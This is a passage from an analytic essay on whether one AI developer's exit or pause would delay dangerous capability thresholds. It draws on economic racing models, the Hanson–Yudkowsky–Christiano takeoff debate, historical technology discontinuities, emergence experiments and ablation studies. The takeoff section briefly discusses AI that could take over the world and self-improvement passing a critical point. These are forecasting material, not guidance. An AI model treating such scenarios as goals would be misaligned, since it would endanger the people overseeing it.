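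In the pooled model, if rivals recover 80% of the missing developer's contribution, the field loses only 5% of its inputs instead of 25%, and the delay over two years falls from 8 months to 1.3 at *p* = 1. The lag between the developers while they were all working would not show this recovery, because the resources had not yet moved to rivals. Customers who switch to rivals have a similar but slower effect, since their payments would help fund later training.

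Recovery takes time, however, because engineers need to learn a new company's systems and a rival may not have the software to use another company's chips well. If the threshold is only a few months away, little of the contribution may move to rivals in time. The delay can therefore be close to the no-recovery figure for a nearby threshold and far below it for a distant one.

Observers can also mismeasure the lag between developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms' internal and public abilities separately, and in its model rivals can see what a firm has built only after a deployment lag. If one developer reaches the threshold in January and releases its model in June, while another reaches it in March and releases in April, observers who rely on release dates will conclude that the second developer got there first.

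Safety tests add a further error because they may miss an ability a system already has. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the chance of detecting that a system has crossed a threshold. That chance rises with how far beyond the threshold the system has gone and how sensitive the tests are in that range. Two developers that cross on the same day could report it months apart if one tests less thoroughly.

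### When rivals change their effort

In the models so far, the remaining developers work at a fixed pace, apart from what they copy or take over. Economists who study patent races have asked whether firms work harder when they have fewer rivals. In Loury's model, each firm pays for all its research at the start. With more rivals, a firm has a smaller chance of winning but faces the same cost, so it invests less. Total investment still rises, and the invention comes sooner. Conversely, when one firm exits, the others invest more, which offsets only part of the delay.

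*Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes one assumption in Loury's model and reverses the result. Firms pay for research continuously and stop when one of them wins. With more rivals, the race is likely to end sooner, so each firm expects to pay for less time and invests at a higher rate. When one firm leaves, the others therefore slow down. In the separate race, the expected delay is 2 months if the three remaining developers keep their pace, 2.9 months if each works 10% slower, and 1.3 months if each works 10% faster.

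AI developers have both kinds of cost. They cannot easily recover money spent on a data centre, but they can stop paying for rented chips or new staff. Other features of patent-race models fit them less well. *The Timing of Innovation* (Reinganum, 1989) surveyed models in which identical firms compete, the first inventor takes the whole reward, and nothing spills over to the rest. An AI company that reaches a capability second can still sell it, and has often learned from the company that reached it first.

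An earlier paper by Reinganum, *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982), covered this possibility. If a patent protects the winner perfectly, each firm works harder when it has more rivals, as Lee and Wilde also found. A higher reward for imitators reduces every firm's effort, although none can simply wait, because its rivals might never succeed. In one example where imitators earn as much as the inventor, each firm works less when it has more rivals, so an exit would make the others work harder. Reinganum concluded that with imperfect protection, more rivals could either speed up or delay an invention, depending on how they divide the rewards. Patent-race theory therefore cannot settle even whether rivals would shorten or lengthen the delay after an AI developer's exit.

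Rivals can also change how careful they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. If its safety level is *s*, the chance of a disaster is 1 − *s*. Teams may also dislike a rival's success, which the paper calls enmity, *e*. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

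If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 75% with four teams and 67% with three. If every team knows every team's skill, the chance is 80% with four teams and 75% with three. But when teams know only their own skill, and skill matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams can lower the risk, because only low-skilled teams take chances and they are less likely to win against more competitors.

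This model doesn't include dates, so it doesn't estimate how much later the threshold would be reached without a given developer. But safety lowers a team's score in the race, so if one team's exit leads the others to take more care, they may also reach the threshold later. A developer whose own research hardly affects the date could still change both the date and the danger at that date by making the race less intense.

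The response could be much larger if developers fear a shared disaster. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm. If one firm stops and the other continues, the frontier moves as fast as before, so stopping causes no delay. This happens when the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing. When the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival does, so one firm can halt the frontier by stopping.

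For that to happen, the rival has to notice that the developer has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh found that if firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops, even though both would be better off if both did. Doubts about whether the rival is rational can have the same result. So the same developer can be entirely replaceable or decisive, depending on how dangerous its rivals think the technology is and how clearly they can see that the developer has stopped.

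Gan's model gives a result between these extremes. Three racing labs finish the period of rapid progress in 18 months, but they would take 69 months if a common rule set every lab's research share at the level best for the labs jointly. When only one lab adopts that share, its rivals slow down part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule. Gan notes that rivals' responses depend on how the commercial prize works and may not reinforce one lab's restraint.

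In the pooled model, the developer's six-week pause can delay the threshold as much through its effect on rivals as through the developer's own lost work. If the developer pauses alone, the delay is a week and a half at *p* = 1. If all its rivals also paused for six weeks, the delay would be the full six weeks. A one-in-three chance that they do so would double the expected delay to three weeks.

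### What has to be measured

To estimate a real developer's counterfactual delay, one needs to know its share of the work that advances the frontier, how much of that share rivals would take over before the threshold arrives, and the exponent *p*, which measures how strongly the field's pace depends on its total inputs. A developer's share of chips is a poor substitute for its share of the work if it uses the chips badly or if most of its influence comes from ideas. Periods when compute or research staff grew unusually fast or slowly could help estimate *p*, if other causes of progress did not change at the same time.

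The next quantity is how far apart developers would reach the threshold if each worked independently. The usual lags between developers don't measure this, because they reflect copying as well as independent work. Better evidence would come from cases where developers reached the same capability without access to each other's results, and from how much progress came from a few ideas that only one group was pursuing. How fast followers would progress with nobody ahead of them matters more than how closely they trail the leader. When a leader keeps a method secret for a long time, its rivals' progress partly tests that speed, since they may know that the method works but not how.

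Rivals' response is the hardest quantity to measure. They might invest more, take more care or stop as well. Past pauses are the most direct evidence, but rivals' response to a six-week pause may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a permanent exit. The estimate also depends on the distance to the threshold. If the threshold is far away, a permanent slowdown delays it by more, but rivals also have more time to replace the developer's contribution.

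## Jumps and simultaneous discovery in the history of technology

Two of these quantities have a long record outside AI: how much progress comes from a few large steps, and how soon someone else would have taken the same step. The first became a dispute about AI mainly through Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on the risks of advanced AI.

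### Hanson: many small innovations

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else (*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, 2013). Hanson expected AI to arrive as the Industrial Revolution did, with many people improving many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in anywhere from a few hours to a few years.

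Hanson's best argument is the general record of innovation. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, most innovation consists of many small improvements with an occasional bigger one, and progress measured by citations doesn't look lumpy in any academic field. A team that finds one small improvement gains a small lead, and to gain a large one it would have to out-innovate the rest of the world, which is also trying as hard as it can.

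Most fields show nearly the same spread of citations once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson reasoned that if a few big results drove machine learning more than they drive other fields, its citations should be more unequal too. But he acknowledged that citations might track a paper's rank within its field instead of the size of its advance, in which case every field would show the same spread however uneven its progress.

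Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind that discarded human knowledge of the board game Go and still surpassed earlier programs. Hanson answered that one large earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He accepts some exceptions, such as nuclear weapons. The record of ordinary innovation cannot show whether AI is another exception.

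### Christiano: a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) argues for the gradualist side that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one that has already transformed the world. Christiano predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, notes that world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year, which is "slow" only compared with what might follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts lists alongside Christiano's, defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries.

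The argument for gradual progress relies on competition. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could only transform it. In a written debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano added that individual projects often improve suddenly when they adopt a technique they had lacked, but the best system in the world rarely does, because its builders have already used the easy techniques. He attributed the sudden progress in Go to a large lab entering a field where individual programmers had set the record, and thought that even this jump equaled only a few years of earlier progress. Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff in AI about a one-in-three chance.

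If Christiano is right, a leader's closest rivals are usually just below any threshold the leader has crossed. But continuous progress can be very fast. Christiano imagines AI doubling the pace of AI research, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. Suppose a follower works independently and stays three months behind. When systems double in ability every year, the follower has 84% of the leader's ability, and when they double every three months, it has half. The leader's relative advantage has grown, but its exit would still delay the next threshold by only three months.

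### Yudkowsky: thresholds beyond which abilities compound

Yudkowsky replies that a slightly worse version of an invention often exists first and achieves almost nothing. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The prototypes that the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane were not slightly slower aeroplanes.

Yudkowsky's most precise example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists assembled at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes 0.999 more on average, one split leads to a total of about 1,000 (1 / (1 − 0.999)), and the reaction dies out. At 1.001, a reaction, once established, keeps growing until something stops it. The almost-critical pile came only about an hour before the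 critical one. Yudkowsky thinks AI systems that improve AI could pass a similar point, where each improvement leads to slightly more than one further improvement. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that the sudden start of a single pile is a different event from the jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought, so evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

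Christiano answers that before any AI is great at improving itself, some AI will be mediocre at it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines self-improvement broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all the work, and in that sense it has no sharp beginning. The pile example partly supports Christiano. At a factor of 0.5, each human idea would lead to two improvements in total, and at 0.9 to ten, so the field would speed up noticeably before the factor reached 1. Whether rivals can keep up depends on how quickly the factor rises. The Chicago physicists could add a layer to their pile in hours. But if AI's factor takes years to climb from 0.9 to 1.1, several developers may pass 1 at nearly the same time.

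Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what human evolution shows. Alexander notes that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to science and spaceships. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in a mind's design can produce new abilities in many fields at once. Christiano objects that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, so it left large gains unused, whereas AI developers want useful systems and would take such gains early. Yudkowsky replies that humans were not selected for building nuclear plants either, but the abilities they evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting each other turned out to be general enough to build them.

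Even if Christiano's objection is right, features that nobody is trying to improve could change very quickly. Developers work hard to make models better at programming, but they don't try to make them better at helping novices build biological weapons. That ability could jump past a capability threshold even if the general usefulness of models rises smoothly.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet in 2021, so it is hard to say which of them has predicted AI progress better. Christiano expected income from AI coding tools to grow along a smooth curve. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two.

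### AI Impacts' count of past jumps

Both sides appeal to history, so it matters how often technologies have jumped. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated substantially in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas. The researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, then looked for measures with usable historical data.

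The researchers measured a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers recorded every jump of more than ten years and classed those of 100 years or more as large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly fell outside it, which they judged case by case.

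The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events, since one event can cause jumps in several trends. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large robust jump. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend, so most progress came in other ways, even in trends that the researchers had picked for their jumps. That fits Hanson's picture of innovation. But in the twelve trends with large robust jumps, the share was 38%, which is substantial.

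Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that over about a thousand years explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They relied on newly discovered physics, needed a critical mass of material and cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. But AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar.

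Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, show how hard it can be to credit a jump to one contributor. Physicists thought the theory of the time ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, only 26 years ahead of the trend. The next year a related material reached more than 90 kelvin, a jump of 140 years. Counting jumps would give most of the credit to the second discovery, even though researchers knew where to look because of the first.

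The first ceramic superconductors also started a period of faster progress, with the record temperature rising by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Grace noticed the same pattern in other technologies. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a developer who causes a jump may also help others reach later thresholds sooner.

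### What the count can and cannot be used for

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Missing records can also create false jumps. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, possibly because nobody has found data on the machines just before them.

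The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers fit to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, it was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the warships that Grace used for comparison had been growing faster and faster, and if that acceleration was the real trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

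The choice of measure matters even more. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. A designer can push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing others, as the German army did with the Paris Gun in the First World War. It fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate, carried a small payload and often needed new barrels. Overall AI performance is therefore likely to improve more smoothly than any one ability, but capability thresholds usually concern particular abilities.

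Two of the trends AI Impacts studied came from AI, and neither had a jump worth ten years of progress. Chess programs improved so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that many people consider a breakthrough, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. But a ten-year cut-off is too coarse for judging whether one developer's contribution is decisive, because a jump worth two years of progress would not appear in AI Impacts' count and could still put one company past a threshold long before its rivals.

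### How often others make the same discovery

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes nearly inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts and enough able people to combine them.

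The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that independent rediscovery is the normal pattern in science. He held that many discoveries with only one known discoverer would have had more if scientists did not so often abandon a project, leaving their work unrecorded, when a rival publishes first. Of 264 multiple discoveries he examined, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and the rest had more.

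Merton's timing data support replaceability less than his totals do. About a fifth of the rediscoveries came within a year and another 18% within two years, but about a third took ten years or more. If the discoverers worked independently, a ten-year gap means the first one mattered a great deal. Intervals in AI may be far shorter, since more people now work on the same problems and news travels faster.

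A list of multiple discoveries also leaves out the discoveries that only one person made, so its length doesn't show how common rediscovery is. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's figures with a thousand blindfolded people who each reach at random for one of a thousand apples. On average, 184 apples would be chosen by two people and 61 by three, close to Merton's counts of 179 discoveries made by two people and 51 made by three. But 368 apples, or 58% of those chosen, would be chosen by exactly one person. Merton's list is therefore compatible with most discoveries having a single discoverer. Price's model leaves out time, however, and somebody else might pick a neglected apple the following year.

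Merton also used multiple discoveries to explain what makes a great scientist. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had shared at least 32 discoveries with others, so none of them depended on Kelvin. But it took many other scientists to make them all, and Merton concluded that a genius does the work of many less gifted people. Without a frontier developer, rivals might similarly be able to produce each of its results, but only by taking time from other work, so the field would be a little slower overall.

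People can also disagree about whether two discoveries are the same. Thomas Kuhn, in *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959), studied four scientists who announced the principle of energy conservation between 1842 and 1847, and found that no two had said quite the same thing. Rediscovery looks more common the more broadly a discovery is defined. AI has the same problem, because two models that cross the same threshold for hacking may be good at different kinds of attack.

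Modern databases avoid some of these problems. In *Scooped!* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied teams racing to determine protein structures. Teams deposit their results in a shared database, which keeps them confidential until publication, so Hill and Stein could identify rivals who had solved the same structure before either result was public. The teams that lost were only 2.5% less likely to publish, and their papers received 20% fewer citations. In these races, the world would have had the structure soon anyway. However, the method finds only rivals who had nearly finished, and the field is one where everyone can see which problems remain. AI developers competing on the same benchmarks are in a similar situation, but those looking for a new training method don't know in advance what they need to find.

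### Large jumps with replaceable authors

A technological jump can be large even when many people are close to making it. Yudkowsky, for example, expects AI to cross a decisive threshold suddenly, and also expects that if one group held back, another would go ahead.

John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, travelling about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Aeroplanes had been improving gradually since 1903, but they could not beat ships across the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. For carrying a military payload, the flight was a jump of 351 years. But a newspaper had offered a large prize, and Grace notes that several other teams were preparing to fly. Without Alcock and Brown, one of those teams would probably have made the same jump soon afterwards.

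The transatlantic telegraph is a better case for a decisive contributor. The first cable, in 1858, carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took more than a week. It failed after about a month, and eight years passed before another cable worked, mostly for lack of support. One businessman, Cyrus Field, led all five attempts, put in his own money and raised more after each failure. He contributed persistence and funding more than a rare idea. Grace thinks he may have brought the telegraph forward by years, though the jump would have been about as large whoever laid the cable.

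People who could match a result may not do so for a long time if they have little reason to try. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss, and it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship. AI developers want most of the same abilities, so this is less likely to explain a delay among them, but it could still apply to an expensive ability with few customers.

When progress is smooth, a famous contributor may have had little effect on the trend. American cotton production was growing about as fast before Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 as after it, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years. But smooth progress can also depend heavily on one organisation. Chips have improved fairly steadily for decades, but manufacturers have relied on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced ones. Similarly, in the pooled model,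 one developer's exit can delay a threshold by months even though the trend never jumps.

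## Experiments on where sudden gains come from

Small AI models are cheap enough that researchers can train them hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time. History can't be rerun this way, for example to see what would have happened to the telegraph without Cyrus Field. Some of these experiments test whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. If they do, one large training run could cross a capability threshold while every rival still looks far from it. Other experiments remove individual ideas from a model's design to measure how much each one contributed, which is evidence about how much a single research result can matter.

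### Emergent abilities and the scoring critique

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper collects dozens of examples. On simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in the network), and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected a flaw in the architecture. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing, with about eight times as much computation and no major change of architecture.

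Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large set of tests appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the model ranks the right option highest, and the other only if the whole answer matches exactly. When Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, scores rose smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under exact matching. The team also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

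Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, the models gave steadily higher probabilities to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they could not tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise.

### How a smooth cause produces a real threshold

Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent and a model succeeds at each with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*^50. Raising success per step from 90% to 99% raises success on the whole task from about 0.5% to about 60%.

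| Success per step | Success on 50 steps | Longest task completed at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 steps |
| 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 60% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 692 steps |

A researcher who gives partial credit will see gradual improvement here, as Schaeffer and his co-authors would predict. But someone attempting a cyberattack may gain nothing from completing 45 of its 50 steps. All-or-nothing scoring then reflects how the attack works, so the threshold is real even though the improvement behind it is gradual.

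A sharp threshold does not by itself give one developer more influence over when it is reached. Suppose the error rate per step halves every six months. If one developer's absence left that rate a tenth higher on every date, the field would reach any given error rate, and therefore any given success rate on the whole task, about 25 days later, however steeply the success rate was climbing. The steepness does affect how far apart developers look on a given day. When the leader completes the task 60% of the time, a follower six months behind completes it 36% of the time, and one a year behind only 13%.

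Real models do not fail at a constant rate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this test was getting the whole sequence right less than half the time. Models were more likely to make errors when they could see their own earlier mistakes. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this problem.

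Among those reasoning models, OpenAI's GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 steps in one go, while the next best, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432. If steps fail independently, a fivefold difference in length requires only a fivefold difference in the error rate per step, and both rates here would be well below 1%. A small advantage on each step can therefore make a developer look far ahead on long tasks.

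### Training the same model many times

Most studies of emergence train one model of each size. But training involves chance: a number called the seed determines the model's random starting weights and, usually, the random order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models generalising well to the longer numbers and others failing almost completely.

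As the models grew, the share of copies that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at one size. Someone who trained a single copy at each size could see either a sudden breakthrough or steady improvement, depending on the seed. Copies still fell into two groups, successes and failures, when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous score, so harsh scoring cannot be the whole explanation. No copy succeeded below a certain size, but that size was smaller than the one at which most copies succeeded.

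They found the same pattern in two of Alibaba's Qwen language models. They reset part of each model, then trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, only some copies of the model with half a billion parameters learned to answer in the required format. All the copies of a model three times as large learned it.

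In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for the cause of sudden gains. They examined saved versions of ten copies of a model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and recorded when each copy learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten copies learned it at each of the two largest sizes. But each copy that learned the task did so abruptly, at an unpredictable point in training.

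The jump came when the model's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier words to use, began selecting the relevant ones. Baherwani and colleagues made up to 16 heads in the version saved just before the jump select the same words as they did after it. This recovered most of the new ability. So an ability can appear suddenly within a single training run for an identifiable reason, even though the chance that it appears changes smoothly with size.

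It is less clear how common such jumps are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. The other 28 included tasks where performance got worse as models grew, fluctuated or showed no trend, so not all of them were jumps.

If the same randomness affects frontier models, which developer crosses a threshold first depends partly on luck. Suppose five developers each train one model at a size where 40% of runs acquire some ability. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, and it falls to 87% if one developer drops out. That developer has about a 5% chance of being the only one to succeed at that size. Without it, its rivals would probably succeed with their next, larger models, so the likely delay is one generation. The effect may be even smaller, because a developer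 that notices a missing ability can train for it directly.

### Taking ideas out of a language model

The other experiments concern research ideas. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which ideas were responsible. It uses ablation, which means removing a component or replacing it with an older version, and measuring how much more computation the model needs to perform equally well.

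Gundlach and colleagues started with a small Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all of today's language models, and varied its optimiser, its method of tracking word order and other components. Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from the older LSTM design, improved it 7.9 times, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7. Separate estimates can therefore overstate the combined gain, just as estimates of the difference each developer makes can add up to more than the developers' joint effect. Including published estimates for better data and other untested ideas brought the total to about 76 times, still roughly 290 times too small to explain the overall efficiency gain.

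Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether some ideas become more valuable as computation grows. They compared two designs: an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary, and a Transformer, which can look directly at any earlier word. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer. No model can predict text perfectly, so they measured each model's error above an estimated minimum. On their fitted curves, ten times as much computation cuts this excess by about 19% for a Transformer and 14% for an LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage keeps growing. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Putting older components back into the Transformer hardly changed the slope of its curve.

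The other idea whose benefit grew with scale was a rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data. OpenAI researchers had recommended in 2020 that model size should grow much faster than the amount of data. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change from published formulas, without training new models. Extrapolating everything to the computation typical of notable models in 2023 gave these results:

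| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain (on a log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other ideas counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, which is strong evidence that progress in ideas is lumpy. That explained gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and the researchers suggest that better data or many small untested ideas could explain the difference.

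Much of the progress that looked like a steady flow of inventions may have come from growing computation, which made one old invention more valuable. The efficiency of ever-larger modern models, measured against LSTMs, rises by about 63% a year even if nobody invents anything new. A decisive idea may also leave no visible jump in the record. The Transformer improved efficiency by an estimated factor of 77 at 2017 scale, and much of its later benefit arrived gradually as training runs grew.

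### Replies in 2026

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that such ideas matter but warns against relying on one paper that extrapolates across five orders of magnitude of computation. It treats better data as at least as important, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation.

Patel and Han tested that explanation in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one public model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. At their largest scale, 10^19 operations, the improvement in data was worth a factor of 12.0 and that in design 3.7. The text collections were mostly different selections from the same public crawl of the web, so other groups could probably have made similar improvements. But Patel and Han do not conclude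 that work on model design mattered little. Many design changes keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that would not show up in small runs. Careful selection of data may also help small models more than large ones.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated their case. They had counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Two later studies found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, and in both the gain grew with scale. Forethought also calculated, using figures from an earlier version of the ablation study, that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold by 2025 with the actual growth in computation, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations.

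Progress looks more continuous when the size of the model is fixed. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) analysed a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and in the contest's medium-sized class nearly all new records beat the old ones by modest amounts. Many contributors made these gains, though some of their tricks may work only at one model size.

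### What one idea or one training run is worth

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a field without the Transformer would have needed about four extra years of growth to make up for a 352-fold loss in efficiency. Losing the better balance of model size and data would have set the field back about 11 months, and losing a typical small improvement of 1.5-fold about three and a half months. Ablation doesn't measure how soon another group would have found the missing idea or a substitute for it. These figures assume that nobody would have, so they are closer to upper limits on the counterfactual delay than to estimates of it.

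Forethought gives a reason to expect that researchers would rediscover a missed idea. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, which researchers could hardly overlook. A late discovery may also set the field back only briefly, because the gain depends on how much computation the field has when it adopts the idea, not on how long it has had the idea. If researchers had invented the Transformer two years later, they could have caught up quickly on efficiency. The delay would have lasted longer if other ideas or investment had depended on it.

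But somebody has to test the idea at a large enough scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea of this kind can look unremarkable in a small experiment, and some might even make small models worse. If only one developer has enough computing power to run the decisive test, that developer's absence could delay the discovery until a rival has enough too.

A single large training run that uses known methods adds less than the word "emergence" suggests. On the Transformer curve, doubling the computation cuts the excess error by about 6%. If errors on each step of the 50-step task fell in the same proportion, doubling the computation would raise a model's success rate on the whole task from 36% to 39%, and a tenfold increase would raise it from 36% to 44%. A rival with half the computation and the same methods would match the larger run in about six months if its computation grew 4.1-fold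 a year. The run could matter much more if it showed the value of an idea that had looked useless in smaller models.

### From small models to the frontier

The largest models in the ablation study used around 10^18 operations, while the largest training runs of 2025 used about a hundred million times as many. Extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in the fitted curves. If the difference between the slopes for LSTMs and Transformers were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain at the scale of 2023 would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the measured results at 10^16 operations held fixed. The version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* listed for the 2026 ICML conference gave the total as 6,930 times, about twice the figure in the later revision. In both versions, ideas that gain value with scale account for close to 90% of the total on a log scale, so that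 conclusion is more secure than the total.

The settings of a training run, such as how large a correction the model makes after each error, can also distort a comparison. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are especially sensitive to these settings. They could not find a reliable relation between model size and performance when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. In the ablation study, Gundlach and colleagues tuned only the correction size, and they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers.

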